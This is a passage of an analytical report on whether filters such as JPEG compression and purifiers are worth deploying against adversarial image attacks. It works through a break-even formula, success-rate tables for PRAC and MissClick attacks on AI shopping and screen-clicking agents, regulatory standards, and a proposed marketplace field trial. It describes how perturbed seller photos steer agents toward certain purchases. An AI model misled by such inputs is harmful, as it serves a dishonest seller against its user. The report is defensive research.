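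The other cases needed different remedies or none. A printed patch on a hat can defeat face recognition, but it also draws guards' attention, and cropping the image or varying the match threshold would make it less effective. In the Chinese tax fraud, the authorities could have required people to register in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. An attack on a speaker recognition system appeared to need a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone, and accepting calls only from registered phones would add a separate barrier.

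Eight published cases can't show what most companies face, but the cheapest remedy in them was often outside the model. For evasion in general, Raff and colleagues suggest making users register with a credit card, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. Requiring registration lowers p, whereas a filter lowers the share of attacks that succeed.

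Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies that supply models to many customers. Governments face hostile states that can pursue several routes of attack at once, banks offer attackers large rewards, and an attacker who compromises a supplier can reach all of its customers. Raff and colleagues advise these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, harden the models at highest risk, and change the processes around them. Other companies should keep robustness in their long-term plans, because once they have closed the easier routes, an adversarial attack may be the easiest one left.

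### The same calculation for a filter

Raff and colleagues do not apply their model to preprocessing. This report adapts the model to do that, and the calculation does not come from any of the studies whose figures it uses.

A filter leaves the model alone, so training costs drop out, but the assumption that a defence stops every attack has to go as well. Let s be the attack success rate without the filter, s′ the rate with it, and r the cost of running the filter on one image. The filter pays when

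p(s − s′)cₐ > (1 − p)z·cₙ + r.

The PRAC attack on a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL gives values for s and s′, both for a seller who ignores JPEG compression and for one who prepares for it. These rates include purchases of the seller's product that would have happened anyway, but those largely cancel out in the difference between s and s′. The closest figure for z comes from the similar web shop of Lin and colleagues, where JPEG compression lowered performance on unattacked pages by 3 points.

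The table gives the share of inputs that would have to be attacks for the filter to break even, ignoring the resources needed to run it. It adds three cases, each with all its numbers from a single study. The two *MissClick* rows each cover a model that chooses where to click on a screen, and the last row covers the fast version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier that Lin and colleagues tested. In these three rows, the attack success rates with the filter in place are upper limits, so the break-even shares are too.

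| Filter and attack | Clean cost | Attack success without and with filter | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, PRAC, attacker unaware | 3.0 points | 93.3%, 21.6% | 4.0% | 0.042% |
| JPEG, PRAC, attacker prepared | 3.0 points | 93.3%, 53.3% | 7.0% | 0.075% |
| JPEG, *MissClick* on OS-Atlas, unaware | 4.95 points | 75.1%, 21% | 8.4% | 0.092% |
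| JPEG, *MissClick* on UGround, unaware | 0.79 points | 72.9%, 17% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| Purifier, web shop, unaware | 3.0 points | 61.7%, 15% | 6.0% | 0.064% |

The two PRAC rows combine attack success that Seip and Hein measured at JPEG quality 75 with the performance lost on clean inputs, which Lin and colleagues measured at quality 60 on different pages. The rows therefore illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for or against JPEG.

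If the two costs are equal, a filter is worthwhile only when attacks are more frequent than most operators are likely to see. If they differ by a factor of a hundred, one attack in about 2,400 inputs would justify using JPEG against an unaware attacker, and one in about 1,300 against a prepared one. The cost ratio therefore matters far more than whether the attacker knows about the filter, as long as the filter stops a fair share of prepared attacks. If a better attack raised s′ to s, the filter would have no benefit at any cost ratio.

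In the two *MissClick* rows, the same compression protected both models about equally well, but it caused six times as many extra errors on clean inputs for OS-Atlas, which raised the break-even share by the same factor. An operator therefore cannot estimate these extra errors from a test on someone else's model.

The cost of running JPEG compression is negligible, but a purifier's is not. The purifier in the last row needs about four seconds of processor time per page, which costs about a third of a cent at an assumed price of $3 per hour. If an ordinary error costs $1, the 3-point drop in clean accuracy costs three cents per page, and the processor time hardly matters. But if an ordinary error costs one cent, as it might when a moderation model hides a harmless picture, the processor time costs more than ten times as much as the extra errors.

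### Numbers that nobody has measured in use

Yuan and colleagues searched two Chinese platforms and found one disguised advertisement per 930 images, an attack rate of 0.11%. This is above the table's thresholds for costly attacks, but it is the wrong rate to use here because p and s in the formula have to refer to the same kind of attack. The advertisers made crude, visible changes, and a filter designed for faint perturbations may do nothing against those.

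A count of attacks cannot be turned into a rate without the total number of checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, but they do not give the number of checks that ID.me carried out in that period.

*Success against the whole system.* Researchers have measured how often attacks succeed against a few production cars, and the results differ greatly between hiding signs and faking them. For most other products, they have tested attacks only on the model. Raff and colleagues note that no benchmark for studying attacks on an entire system is readily available.

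Attack success also changes when the same model does a slightly different task. Seip and Hein moved PRAC from their shop, with five products on a page, to an imitation of Airbnb with eight listings. Average success across four models fell from 83.7% to 50.5%. On Qwen3-VL it stayed close to 90%, but on GLM-4.6V it dropped from about 79% to 25.5%, compared with 9.8% for an unaltered listing. An operator who used the shop's value of s would greatly overestimate the risk to a booking agent built on GLM-4.6V.

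*Loss of clean performance on live traffic.* All the published figures come from test collections, and some are very uncertain. The 3.0-point loss for JPEG in the web shop has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.5. That uncertainty alone means the break-even share against an unaware attacker could be anywhere from 1.4% to 7.1%. On 200 new pages, Lin and colleagues measured a loss of 1.0 point, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.5. That result is compatible with no loss, in which case JPEG would be worth using however rare attacks were.

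Products that do the same job also perform differently on unaltered images. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial moderation services on the same 1,000 unaltered images. OpenAI's service rated 8.8% of them safe, Amazon's 3.8% and Google's 1.5%. These gaps are larger than the accuracy many filters lose on unaltered images, so changing provider could raise or lower an operator's accuracy more than adding compression would.

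*Adaptation by attackers.* Laboratory tests, such as those of PRAC and *DRIFT* behind JPEG, measure what a prepared attacker can achieve. No study has measured how many real attackers would prepare, or how long they would take. A filter that holds for a year may be worth far more than one that holds for a week, but these tests would not show the difference.

*The harm from each success.* Total losses are known for some fraud cases, but few other attacks have any figure. The harm from a successful attack, relative to that from an ordinary mistake, also varies widely between products. A shopper whose agent picks a dishonest seller's shirt loses about as much as one whose agent makes an honest mistake, so the 4% to 7% thresholds may apply there. An agent that sends a user's calendar to a stranger does far more damage than one that misreads a date.

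### What standards and regulators ask for

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the US government's main reference on these attacks, but following it is voluntary. They recommend testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, and deliberately do not set an acceptable level of risk because this depends on the application. The three defences they consider most promising are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that no perturbation within a given budget can change a network's answer, but it works only for fairly small networks. They do not include compression, blurring or resizing among the most promising defences.

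Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate. For cars, UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and test their security measures before a vehicle type is approved. Neither sets a perturbation budget that a product must withstand, a maximum attack success rate, or a limit on how much accuracy a defence may lose on clean inputs.

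General safety standards set numerical limits on failure rates. *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023) applies IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, to image classifiers. For a component that works continuously and could cause a death, the paper gives a limit of less than one failure in 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. Confirming such rates directly would take between 10⁷ and 10¹² test images after every software change.

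Meyers and colleagues propose a shortcut: attack the model and treat its failures as the worst case. They divide the number of wrong answers by the time the model takes to classify the images, and conclude that every version of ResNet they tested misses the standard by a wide margin. Every defence they tried also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

Their conclusion is correct but has little to do with attackers. A camera system that processes 30 frames a second and misreads one frame in a million would exceed the limit by a factor of 30 million, even without an attack. No image classifier could meet this standard frame by frame. The shortcut also treats every image as attacked, so it gives an upper bound on failures, not an estimate of how often they will happen.

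If Meyers and colleagues read the standard correctly, each component must meet the requirement by itself, so a detector placed beside the model might not count towards compliance. By their reading, developers must also retest the system after every software change. Evtimov and colleagues considered quick updates a main advantage of defences placed around a model, but a carmaker that had to repeat its safety tests for each new filter would lose much of that advantage.

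Researchers have come closer than regulators to a usable test. Lin and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a purifier for AI agents to measure how much accuracy it loses on unattacked images, focusing on the part of the image that decides the answer, such as the product photo. The test should count the purifier's random draws exactly as the deployed agent would. The purifier should also beat simple filters that lose the same accuracy, and face an attack optimised through the purifier itself. To check that the attack is not too weak, testers run it for longer to see whether accuracy keeps falling, and confirm that accuracy does not rise when the attacker may make larger changes.

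### A field trial

An online marketplace whose shopping agents look at sellers' photos could measure most of the missing numbers within a year. It could start by running the filter in the background. The agent would act on the unfiltered page as usual, while a second copy of the agent recorded its choice from the filtered page. People would then check only the pages where the two choices differed, because pages where the choices matched cannot affect the difference in accuracy.

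If the choices differed on 6% of pages, a test of about 25,000 pages would estimate the accuracy lost on clean pages with an interval 0.6 points wide, compared with 4.5 points in the laboratory test of 200 pages. People would have to check only the 1,500 or so pages where the choices differed.

Estimating the attack rate, p, requires a separate random sample. Raff and colleagues recommend regular audits in which people carefully relabel randomly chosen inputs, because the result gives an upper bound on p. Checking only the pages where the filter changed the choice would miss every attack that survives the filter. If auditors found no attacks among 7,200 photos, the marketplace could be 95% confident that p was below 0.042%, the lowest threshold for PRAC in the table.

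That figure assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see, which is unlikely with faint perturbations. They would see that the agent had made a mistake, but not why. A test team could measure what share of attacks the auditors miss by uploading its own attacked photos without telling them. If the auditors recognised 40% of the planted photos, the marketplace would need to audit about 18,000 photos and find no attacks to reach the same conclusion.

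The team could also use the planted photos to estimate s and s′. They should upload the photos through the normal seller page, so that they pass through all the site's resizing and compression, and count only completed orders from test accounts. One group of testers would know nothing about the filter, a second would know its type, and a third would have several weeks and as many queries as a real seller could make. With 400 attempts per group, each success rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

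Test teams cannot show how real sellers would respond, so the marketplace would then switch the filter on for a random half of its sellers and leave it on for several months. It should assign each business, rather than each photo, to one of the halves. Otherwise a seller could upload the same picture until it landed in the unfiltered half. Comparing successful attacks in the two halves each month would help show whether sellers were learning to get past the filter. At an attack share of 0.04%, a million photos would contain about 400 attacks, which is enough for a rough comparison. If attacks were much rarer, the marketplace would learn little about how sellers adapt, but it would also need the filter less.

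Throughout the trial, staff would record the refunds, working time and other losses caused by each confirmed attack and by a sample of ordinary errors. These records would give a fair estimate of the usual cost ratio but could easily miss a rare, very expensive attack. To account for such attacks, the marketplace would have to work out the largest loss that an agent's permissions allow, for example from its spending limit.

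The results would help other operators only if the marketplace published them, including the number of photos auditors examined and the number of attacks they found, even if it was zero. The marketplace could publish them without disclosing the filter's settings or the details of any successful attack.
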